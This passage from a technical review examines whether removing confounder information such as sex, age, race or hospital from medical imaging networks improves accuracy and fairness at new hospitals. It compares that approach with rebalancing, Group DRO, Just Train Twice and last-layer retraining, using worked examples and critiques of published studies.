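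This disappointing result comes partly from training sets in which hospital and disease were perfectly associated, because no correction based on those data alone can separate the two. But both hospitals were in the training data, which is the easier case for ComBat, since it has no estimates of γ and δ for a new hospital.

Researchers could estimate the correction for a new hospital from a batch of its scans, but without diagnoses they couldn't separate the scanner's effect from a difference in how many patients are ill. Suppose a feature averages 1 in ill patients and 0 in healthy ones, and half of the training patients are ill. A new hospital has an identical scanner, so its scans need no correction, but only a fifth of its patients are ill. The feature's average there is 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the method would add 0.3 to every patient's value, moving healthy people closer to the cut-off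 for disease.

### Brain scans from outside the training hospital

Few brain imaging studies cleanly test confounder removal on held-out sites. Dinsdale and colleagues held out whole scanners, but most of their reliable gain came from averaging the loss by scanner rather than from removal. The closest test of R-MDN used data from later stages of the same data collection.

More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2020), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, predicted sex from scans of brain activity at rest, with brain size and age as confounders. They fitted the regression that removes the confounders either to the whole dataset or only to the training part of each split. Both methods removed the confounders' linear effects and lowered accuracy. Fitting only to the training part gave a better estimate of performance on new data, because information from the test cases could not leak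 into the correction. But the four removal procedures they tested gave mixed results when the dataset and the confounders' distribution changed.

The results of a much larger study look more favourable. In *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, Leming and Im (2025) trained a network on routine scans from 11,015 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested it on 6,662 patients from another hospital and many external sites. They trained an adversary to predict sex, age, site and type of scan from R, and the encoder learned to make every scan resemble the most common group, making women's brains look like men's and CT scans look like MRI. The network reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 on the neurodegenerative diseases, but did little better than guessing on epilepsy and multiple sclerosis.

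To check whether the confounders could explain this, Leming and Im trained a second model on age, sex, ethnicity and technical details of the scan, without the images. On scans that resembled the training data, the main network's AUROC was higher than the second model's by 0.15 for vascular dementia, 0.22 for Pick's disease and 0.28 for Lewy body dementia. The figures for Pick's disease and Lewy body dementia are rough because the external data included only nine patients with the former and 26 with the latter.

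The comparison suggests that the images added useful information, but it cannot show that removing the confounders helped. That would require training the same network without the adversary and testing it at the same sites, and the main results include no such run. Removal may even have hurt performance. The network did much worse with CT or PET scans alone than with MRI, and Leming and Im think the adversary is a likely reason. Few patients had these scans alongside MRI, so the type of scan was correlated with disease, and the network could not remove information about scan type without also losing some about disease.

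## Does removing sex, age or race information help on new populations?

Removing sex, age or race information might carry over to a new hospital better than removing hospital information, because the training data already contain every value of the confounder. The new hospital may have a scanner the network has never seen, but its patients belong to the same sex, age and race groups. It still differs in how common the disease is in each group, how the disease looks, and who labelled the images. Two large studies of medical images seem to disagree about whether removal helps. One found that it rarely improves accuracy, while the other found that networks with less demographic information have more equal error rates across groups at other hospitals.

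### A proof that removal has a price at home

Jones and colleagues divide the input X into X_D, the features that the disease causes, and X_C, the features that the confounder causes. Let R_ord be the representation after ordinary training, and R_rem one that is marginally independent of C. They define two properties that removal should have, using mutual information I:

- **Effective.** Ordinary training would have kept information about C, and removal deletes it: I(C; R_ord) > I(C; R_rem) = 0 in the training population.
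- **Harmless.** R_rem holds as much information about the label as the whole image does: I(Y; R_rem) = I(Y; X) in the population where the network is used.

Their argument that removal cannot have both properties in an unchanged population takes four steps:

1. Ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict Y and drops the rest.
2. If it kept traces of C, then X_C must help to predict Y in the training data even when X_D is known.
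3. R_rem cannot use X_C. If it loses nothing, then X_C must add nothing to X_D in the population of use.
4. If the two populations are the same, steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

Steps 2 and 3 fail when the disease is more common in one group, because X_D is then correlated with C too. If the sign T in the worked example were right for every patient, sex would add nothing and the network would use T alone, but T would still identify the sex of 83% of the patients at α = 5. So R_ord can carry information about C even when X_C is useless. Step 3 has the opposite problem, because a rule can use sex to make its output independent of sex. The rule with equal positive rates described earlier does this when T is right for 75% of patients, as in the original example.

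The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. If R_rem keeps all the information about the label, one can calculate the patient's risk, P(Y=1 | X), from R_rem alone. If R_rem is also independent of C, then so is this risk. An ideal ordinary network outputs exactly this risk, so its predictions were already independent of C and there was nothing to remove. The same reasoning applies within each label. Unless the ideal network's predictions are already independent of C given the label, making R_rem conditionally independent also loses information about the label in the training population.

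Step 1 is also an idealisation, since real networks keep information that barely affects their predictions, as Kim and colleagues found for sex. Removing such information can be nearly harmless in an unchanged population, but there is also little for it to fix. Jones and colleagues concede that removal might also help by preventing overfitting when there is too little training data. They doubt this matters for large networks trained on large datasets, but many medical datasets are small.

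"Harmless" is a strict standard because it compares R_rem with the best possible predictor in the new population, not with the ordinary network. The table shows how this standard applies to the worked example.

| Rule | Accuracy at α = 5 | α = 1 | α = 1/5 | Ill women missed | Ill men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from sex (ordinary training) | 83% | 50% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Equal positive rates (marginal) | 60% | 69% | 77% | 62.5% | 25% |
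| T alone (conditional) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

At α = 1, the marginal rule isn't harmless, because T alone does better, but the rule still beats the ordinary network by 19 points. The theorem therefore rules out a gain in accuracy only when the population stays the same and data is unlimited.

### Experiments on eleven combinations of images and attributes

For populations that do change, Jones and colleagues hypothesized that the value of removing confounder information depends on how the bias entered the training data and on how easily a network can predict the confounder from the image.

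They tested both on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, using chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the back of the eye, with sex, age, race or skin type as the confounder. For each combination, they made three biased versions of the training data by altering the data for half of the ill patients in one group (women, non-white patients, older patients or those with darker skin). They compared ordinary training with an adversary and with a conditional adversary, using five random seeds, for 660 training runs in total. They never altered the test data.

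| Bias in the training data | What happened to half of the ill patients in one group | Effect of removal on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None or negative, in both groups |
| Presentation | Slightly blurred images | Higher for the altered group if C was easy to predict |
| Prevalence | Deleted | Little benefit |
| Annotation | Relabelled as healthy | Little benefit |

The result without added bias fits the theorem. The weak result for prevalence is unsurprising, because deleting half of the ill patients creates only a mild association. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are ill, and T is right 75% of the time. After the deletion, a third of the women in the training set are ill, and the odds that a woman with the sign is ill are 1.5 to 1. The best guess is still to follow T for everyone, so removing sex would change no diagnosis. This experiment therefore can't show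 what removal does at α = 5, where the ordinary network stops using T.

The weak result for annotation is harder to explain. If the labels miss half of the ill women, a woman with the sign has at most a 50% chance of a positive label, however reliable the sign is. A network that recognises sex should therefore miss many ill women, and hiding sex should help. T is equally common in women and men here, so marginal independence would not damage information about T. Most likely, the adversary didn't hide the attribute well. Jones and colleagues chose its strength by checking that the adversary could do no better than guess the larger group, which is weak evidence that the information was removed.

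The gain under presentation bias may come from suppressing blur rather than from hiding the attribute itself. In training, only ill members of one group had blurred images, so blur was a perfect sign of disease, but the test images had no blur. Because blur also revealed the group, adversarial training would tend to suppress it.

Their other hypothesis had stronger support. The more accurately a network could predict the attribute from the image, the better removal performed compared with ordinary training, a statistically significant trend. Where the attribute was hard to predict, removal substantially lowered accuracy in both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that faint traces of an attribute are more entangled with signs of disease.

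That may be right, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of image type. The AUROC for predicting the attribute was at least 0.92 in all six chest X-ray combinations and below 0.90 in all five skin and eye combinations. The datasets also shared one adversary strength, which may have been too high for some of them. The conditional adversary produced the same trends, although its strength was only a twentieth of the marginal adversary's.

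### Encoding and unequal errors at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, measured a fairness gap instead of accuracy. The gap is the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the network misses. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The networks covered four tasks (detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no finding) and four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race). For each pair of task and attribute, they used six training methods, each with twelve settings and three random seeds per setting. Two of the methods were DANN and its conditional version.

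On X-rays, ordinary networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported an age gap of 43 points for eye photographs but gaps below 2 points for skin images.

Networks from which a linear probe could predict the attribute more accurately had larger gaps. When the task was to predict no finding, the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex combined with race. For other tasks, it was 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and fluid, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung. The p-value of the first correlation implies that it was computed from only about 30 networks. The correlations don't prove that encoding the attribute caused the gaps, because the networks differed in training method and settings, which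 could affect both the encoding and the gaps. Shortcut testing, the method used in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, is better suited to that question because it deliberately varies the encoding.

On MIMIC itself, several methods, including DANN, nearly closed some gaps while keeping a similar AUROC. But on the no-finding task, networks with smaller gaps in missed illness had larger calibration differences between groups (a correlation of −0.85 for age) and lower average precision.

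### Fairness at home did not predict fairness elsewhere

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. The correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was as high as 0.98 (fluid, with age), but it was below 0.5 in eight of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, and negative in five of those eight. For a collapsed lung and sex combined with race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

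A change in prevalence alone would not cause this, because it leaves each group's error rates unchanged. So the disease must have looked different or been labelled differently, or the measurements must have been noisy.

Yang and colleagues show how such a gap can arise. They trained a network on CheXpert X-rays from Stanford and tested it on MIMIC. In the no-finding task, the gap between women and men was close to zero on CheXpert. On MIMIC, the share of ill patients whom the network labelled healthy rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 points among men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Removing sex information at Stanford would not necessarily have prevented this, because the move to MIMIC affected women's X-rays more. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, advises training on one's own data whenever there is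 enough.

A hospital without outside data needs another way to choose a network. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to do this, after excluding networks whose AUROC was too far below that of the best ordinary network. Choosing the network in which the attribute was least readable led to smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the home data. When they took the network with the smallest home gap from each training method, DANN's had the smallest average gap on outside data.

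These are averages over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. The reported p-values (as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷) greatly exaggerate the certainty. No rank test on two sets of 42 values can give a p-value that small. The tests probably compared the 1,000 random resamples that Yang and colleagues drew to estimate uncertainty. If so, drawing more resamples would shrink the p-values without adding evidence.

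Some of the 42 gaps must also be very noisy. VinDr, the Vietnamese collection, has about 44 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. If these were spread evenly across ages, only two would come from patients over 80. Only one of the outside collections, CheXpert, records race, so all eight combinations that involve race come from a single hospital.

### Why both studies can be right

The two studies measured different things, so they could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same network. In the worked example at α = 5, switching from sex to T lowers accuracy from 83% to 75%, which Jones and colleagues would record as a loss. The switch also closes a gap of 100 points between ill men and ill women, which Yang and colleagues would record as a success.

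A smaller gap can also mean worse care, because the gap shrinks when the network misses more patients in the group it used to serve better. In the example, switching to T raises detection from 0% to 75% among ill men but lowers it from 100% to 75% among ill women. Yang and colleagues limited this risk by excluding networks with a low AUROC. They don't report that networks with less encoding were more accurate at other hospitals. Since AUROC at home was correlated with AUROC elsewhere, a method that lowers it at home will probably lower it elsewhere too.

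Choosing a network with little encoding is also different from forcing the encoding to zero. Among many trained networks, some may rely on age less than others while diagnosing about as well, and the AUROC requirement excludes any with low encoding that diagnose much worse. An adversary with a fixed strength has no such safeguard. Encoding in the "least readable" network need not be close to zero, because Yang and colleagues measured it only with a linear probe and relative to the other networks. Similarly, in Parikh and colleagues' experiments on edema, DANN produced a small gap while sex remained almost perfectly readable.

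DANN's good result is still evidence that removal itself helps, at least on chest X-rays, where Jones and colleagues also found the attributes easiest to predict and removal least harmful. The studies conflict only if one takes Jones and colleagues to show that removal never helps after a shift, or Yang and colleagues to show that it improves diagnosis.

### Gaps that removal cannot close

A network can miss a larger share of cases in one group than in another even if it does not use the attribute that defines the groups. Suppose it misses 10% of obvious cases and 40% of subtle ones. It will miss 16% of cases in a group where 80% are obvious, and 25% in a group where only half are. Removing all information about group membership would not eliminate this difference.

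Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined how much of the gap between races can be explained this way. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* had raised the concern that networks are more likely to wrongly label patients from under-served groups as healthy. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, then showed that networks can recognise race from X-rays, which suggested a cause.

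But the racial groups in these collections differ in other ways too. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than Asian and white patients. In MIMIC, 16% of Black patients' scans showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 27% for the other two groups. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets to balance such differences, the gaps in error rates partly disappeared. They caution that a network does not necessarily use race just because race can be read from it.

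Harder cases in some groups probably don't fully explain the gaps between groups. In a separate study of the chest X-ray model CheXzero, Yang and colleagues compared the model with three radiologists on 666 images from CheXpert. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, but its gaps between groups were larger for all three findings they highlight. If the gaps arose only because disease was harder to see in some groups, the radiologists would probably show similar gaps.

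Kim and colleagues conducted the closest recent follow-up, testing whether removing race information narrows the AUROC gap between racial groups. In six chest X-ray and general image models, linear removal changed the gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing information about heart failure and atrial fibrillation, which are correlated with race in these data, widened it to 0.079. In a limited check on a second collection, the gap also persisted even though the models made little linear use of race.

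Kim and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against removal than it looks, because AUROC within each race is poorly suited to the question. Their method subtracts the same vector from every patient of a given race. With a linear classifier, this shifts all the scores within that race by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC within the race cannot change unless the classifier is retrained. In the worked example, a network that adds points to every woman's score has the same AUROC in women and men, yet at a common cut-off it misses far more ill men. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that less encoding goes with smaller gaps in missed illness.

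### Changing the image instead of the network

Some of the information about race comes from how hospitals take the X-rays. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that technical settings affect how AI recognises race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. This is encouraging, because settings such as the patient's position can be standardised without hiding any sign of disease. The finding also suggests why removing race information at one hospital may not work at another. If patients of one race are more often X-rayed in a particular position, adversarial training may make the network hide the position, and another hospital may use that position for different patients.

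Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried simple changes to the image. Masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping cuts the image to a box around the lungs, and contrast adjustment evens out local brightness. They trained networks on MIMIC and tested them on 51,627 X-rays from CheXpert. The table shows AUROCs for race and diagnosis on CheXpert, and the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups on both MIMIC and CheXpert.

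| Change to the image | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, CheXpert | Racial gap, MIMIC | Racial gap, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.028 | 0.071 |

Cropping looks best, since race was slightly less readable and the gap was smaller, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. But across the versions, the size of the gap did not track how readable race was. Masking hid race most but left the gap unchanged, while contrast adjustment left race as readable as before but came with a smaller gap. Cropping had the largest gap at the original hospital and the smallest at the new one, which again suggests that fairness at the original hospital may reveal little about fairness elsewhere. None of these patterns is secure, because there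 were only four versions and the differences were small.

It is also unclear whether cropping removed any information about race. On MIMIC, a classifier could predict race from the representation about as well after cropping (0.641) as before (0.639). Sutariya and Petersen used CheXpert only for testing, so the drop there may mean that the race classifier trained on MIMIC transferred less well, not that the representation contained less information about race. Training a new race classifier on CheXpert would show which explanation is right.

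### Age is a different case from sex and race

Removal is harmless only if the attribute provides no further information about the disease at the new hospital, and this is least plausible for age. An enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs are more common in older people almost everywhere. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, removing age lowered the average AUROC by 0.012, compared with 0.0015 for race and less than 0.001 for sex. The fairness gaps in Yang and colleagues' ordinary networks were also largest for age, so removal lowers AUROC most for the attribute with the most inequality to correct.

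Whether to remove sex information depends on the disease. Sex had little to do with the findings that Kim and colleagues studied, but Yang and colleagues give breast cancer as an example where sex is a cause and a network should use it to the right extent. They suggest that race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and that this effect can vary between places and over time. Such an association is more likely to mislead a network at a new hospital, so race is a better candidate for removal than age. Race also has the least outside evidence, because most of the collections don't record it.

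## How does removal compare with rebalancing the data or retraining the last layer?

Designers can also leave sex in the representation and train the network not to rely on it. Some methods change the training data or the loss function so that using sex no longer reduces the training loss, and others correct only the final layer or the predicted risk.

### Balancing the data

Resampling breaks the association between label and confounder before training starts. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe three ways to balance a dataset. Subsetting discards cases until every group is as small as the smallest one, upsampling draws cases from small groups more often, and upweighting multiplies their loss. They balance classes, but the same methods work for the four combinations of Y and C. For upweighting, each case can have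 the weight w = P(Y)/P(Y | C), as in the first step of NuRD. In the worked example at α = 5, the weighted training set looks like this:

| Patients | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the sign | 225 | 75 |
| Women without the sign | 75 | 225 |
| Men with the sign | 225 | 75 |
| Men without the sign | 75 | 225 |

The odds of illness are now 3 to 1 for anyone with the sign and 1 to 3 for anyone without it. The best predictor therefore depends only on T and is right for 75% of patients at any α, although the representation still contains every patient's sex.

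Reweighting reduces precision because a few patients now carry much of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 667, meaning the weighted data hold about as much information as 667 equally weighted patients. Subsetting would keep only 400 of the 1,200 patients. If just 1% of the patients broke the association, the effective sample size after reweighting would be only 48.

Large networks can also memorise the few heavily weighted cases. This may be why, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), networks trained on weighted cases got worse on several datasets as training went on and needed early stopping.

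### Group DRO and Just Train Twice

Group DRO, which the CAMELYON17 benchmark applied to hospitals, can also treat each combination of label and confounder as a group g. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the training data as a mixture of such groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the mixture, while Group DRO solves

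$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

In practice, group DRO keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss during training. It also arrives at T in the worked example, because T has the same loss in all four groups and any use of sex that lowers the loss for ill women raises it for healthy women.

Just Train Twice needs no confounder labels for the training cases. It trains a first network briefly, collects the cases E that this network gets wrong, and trains a second network to minimise

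$$\sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on case i. The method assumes that the first network relies on the confounder. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports this with a proof for a simplified model, in which a network learns the spurious feature first if that feature is strong enough and predicts the label well enough.

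If the first network in the worked example predicts disease from sex alone, E contains exactly the 100 ill men and 100 healthy women. Setting λ = 5 then balances the data. Setting λ = 25 overcorrects to α = 1/5, and the second network learns to treat being a man as a sign of disease.

### Retraining only the last layer

In the worked example, ordinary training gives T a weight of 1.10 and sex a weight of 1.61. Balanced training gives T the same 1.10 and sex a weight of zero, so the ordinary network's only fault is one number in its last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that real networks often have the same fault. Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

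1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a logistic regression on the frozen representations of a small dataset with equally many cases in each group.

On Waterbirds, a network trained on photographs whose backgrounds matched the type of bird 95% of the time was 73.8% accurate in the worst group. This rose to 93.7% when the test photographs had plain grey backgrounds, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on balanced data. A network trained on photographs whose backgrounds always matched improved from 38.4% to 94.0%. These networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds, although they may have gained some of that ability from earlier training on other photographs.

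Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pairs of images. One image was easy to classify (a 0 or a 1) and served as the confounder, while the other was harder and determined the label. A logistic regression on the network's representation could usually recover the harder feature. The regression failed when the easy image predicted the label perfectly and the harder image showed a car or a truck.

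The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on four standard benchmarks. The confounder is the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA (where the task is to recognise blond hair), negation words in MultiNLI, and mentions of identity groups in CivilComments.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
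| Subsetting to equal groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Last-layer retraining roughly matched Group DRO, although it used group labels only for the validation data. It lowered average accuracy by about four points on both Waterbirds and CelebA when the test population resembled the training set.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the argument more directly by retraining the last layer of networks that Group DRO had trained. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 90.6% before retraining, and ordinary training scored 68.8%. After retraining, Group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training scored 91.1%. Across six datasets, including chest X-rays, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining. The gains from Group DRO therefore seem to come mostly from better weights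 in the last layer.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Some earlier studies had found that retraining the last layer helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority cases from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. They also explain why automatic feature reweighting, which uses no group labels, succeeds. It weights each case in proportion to exp(−γp̂), where p̂ is the first network's probability for the correct label, so cases that network predicted poorly count more. This weighting balances the groups indirectly, much as Just Train Twice does.

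Last-layer retraining may work less well on medical images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that it can improve performance on the worst group in medical data but leaves the network susceptible to the confounder. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) cites a theoretical result that, when some labels are wrong, networks learn the real features well only if these are less noisy than the spurious ones. That condition could easily fail when subtle signs of disease appear next to an obvious chest drain.

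A more favourable result comes from Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They trained a network to detect a collapsed lung in CheXpert images, where 75% of the ill patients had a chest drain. On test cases that contradicted the association, its AUROC was only 0.23. They then left the network alone and corrected its predicted risks, as if the disease were equally common with and without a drain. If r is the predicted risk, π_c the prevalence in the patient's group and π* a common reference prevalence, the corrected odds are

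$$\frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-\pi_c}{\pi_c} \cdot \frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

In the worked example with π* = 1/2, the correction lowers a woman's odds from 15:1 to 3:1 with the sign and from 5:3 to 1:3 without it, which makes them the same as a man's. On the X-rays, fitting the correction for each group on weighted validation data raised the AUROC on the contradicting cases to 0.73. The representation must therefore already have contained usable signs of disease.

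Kina and Petersen also compared methods by the harmonic mean of two AUROCs, one for cases that fit the association and one for cases that contradict it. Ordinary training scored 0.37, last-layer retraining 0.56, a conditional adversary 0.68 and the corrected ordinary network 0.73. However, the test set had only 100 images. Most of the drain labels came from another network, and Kina and Petersen kept only the images it was most confident about, so the drains were probably easier to detect than usual.

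The correction also overshot with two frozen foundation models. With one of them, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on contradicting cases and fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on the other cases. If the drain no longer affected the predictions, the two AUROCs should be about equal.

### Averaging over the confounder

Kina and Petersen's correction requires C for every new patient. Backdoor adjustment, which Landeiro and Culotta used against confounding shift, requires it only in training. The classifier learns from X and the recorded C together. For a new patient, it calculates the risk at each value of C and averages:

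$$\text{adjusted risk}(x) = \sum_c P(Y=1 \mid X=x,\, C=c)\,P(C=c)$$

Suppose X in the worked example consists only of T. Among patients with the sign, women have a risk of 0.94 and men 0.38, which average to 0.66. Among patients without it, the risks are 0.63 and 0.06, which average to 0.34. The adjusted risk is this average, so it ranks patients exactly as T does.

The method fails when the input X also reveals the confounder C. If the classifier can predict sex from the scan, it may split the weight for sex equally between the scan and the recorded value, and averaging then cancels only half of it. A deep network could give the recorded value no weight. The method therefore suits simple classifiers, such as those based on word counts, better than networks that can easily predict sex from an X-ray.

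### Direct comparisons

In Müller and Berens's benchmark, rebalancing alone nearly matched the best removal methods on chest X-rays. Adding an adversary undid some of the benefit of rebalancing, lowering the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.72 on the test set with the reversed association. Combining removal with rebalancing did help on retinal scans, where the confounder was an artificial image filter. The AUROC was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with rebalancing, 0.93 with an adversary, and 0.98 with rebalancing plus a distance-correlation penalty. Results from this last combination also varied much less between training runs than those from rebalancing alone.

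In May 2026, Sheng and colleagues compared HyPA, their method of subtracting a confounder update from a prompt, with Group DRO, Just Train Twice, last-layer retraining, invariant risk minimisation and the adversarial method DANN. HyPA had a higher average AUPRC across test shifts on nearly all five text datasets. They reported these results only in a scatter plot, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They also left out plain reweighting and backdoor adjustment, which should both do well in this design because one in six training cases breaks the association.

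Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, took another approach. They trained a teacher network on a fifth of the images, which were free of the confounder, and a student network on the rest, which were not. Small classifiers attached to the inner layers of both networks predict the diagnosis, and the student's loss includes the divergence between its predictions and the teacher's:

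$$L_Y + \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i^{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

The confounders were artificial, either faint noise or a small square. In the training data, the association between the confounder and illness was 95%. The table shows the difference in the share of ill patients detected between images that fitted this association and images that contradicted it.

| Method | X-rays, noise | X-rays, square | Skin, noise | Skin, square |
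|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Distillation | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The comparison gives distillation an advantage, because the teacher learned from clean images and Boland and colleagues did not tune the other methods for these data. They also did not compare distillation with retraining the last layer on the same clean images, which would show whether distillation adds anything. When the association was only 75%, the differences between methods were smaller, and Group DRO did about as well as distillation on skin images with a randomly placed square.

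After training with a perfect association, distillation reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 on X-rays from another hospital. This was about the same as the 0.74 of a network trained entirely on clean images, while ordinary training reached 0.46 to 0.69. This comparison excludes Group DRO and Just Train Twice because neither can work without cases that break the association.

Each of these groups except Müller and Berens found that its own method performed best or nearly best. Differences in tuning could explain some of that.

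### Choosing the strength without data from the new population

Nearly all these methods have a setting for how strongly they correct, such as the weight of an adversary, the multiple of a task vector or the λ of Just Train Twice. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually every method uses group-labelled data to choose its settings, even if it trains without group labels. Choosing by average accuracy on validation data that resemble the training data would favour models that still rely on the confounder. In the worked example, it would select the rule that follows sex rather than T.

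Recorded values of C solve part of the problem. If a_yc is the accuracy among patients with label y and confounder c, then accuracy in a new population is

$$\sum_{y,c} P_{\text{new}}(Y=y,\, C=c)\; a_{yc}$$

If P(X | Y, C) stays the same, a designer can estimate all four accuracies from the original hospital's data and calculate the overall accuracy for any α. The worst-group accuracy is then the lowest accuracy any mix of the four groups could produce. It is 75% for T and zero for the rule that follows sex.

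The harmonic mean that Kina and Petersen use also works here. T scores 0.75. Adding a slight weight on sex, which HyPA's selection rule would not detect, lowers the score to 0.70.

These estimates are noisy when few cases don't fit the association. A validation set of 240 patients from the worked example would contain only 20 ill men, so an accuracy of 75% among them would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

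The estimates also don't cover a new scanner or a different presentation of the disease, which change P(X | Y, C). The CAMELYON17 results showed that testing at a second hospital doesn't reliably predict performance under these changes. One alternative is Yang and colleagues' rule of choosing the network whose representation encodes the least information about the attribute, but this predicts smaller fairness gaps rather than higher accuracy.

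### When removal still has the advantage

Rebalancing or last-layer retraining is simpler for one known confounder and one task, if enough cases break the association. Removal is more useful when a hospital shares its representations. These don't include the corrected last layer, so another user who trains a new classifier on confounded data can reintroduce the shortcut. The confounder can also still be read from the representations, which matters if it reveals something private, such as a patient's treatment. In Müller and Berens's retina experiment, a classifier could still identify the image filter from the representation 80% of the time after rebalancing, compared with 55% after they added the distance-correlation penalty.

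Removal can also help when very few cases break the association, if the designer has other data about the confounder. Balancing needs Y and C for the same patients, but neither Confounder Filtering nor the confusion loss of Dinsdale and colleagues does. Both methods still rely on the assumption that removing what they learn about the confounder won't also remove the signs of disease.

In the last case, the representation's features mix information about the disease and the confounder, which is why NuRD has a second step. Balancing alone can leave such a network relying on the confounder, so removal complements balancing.
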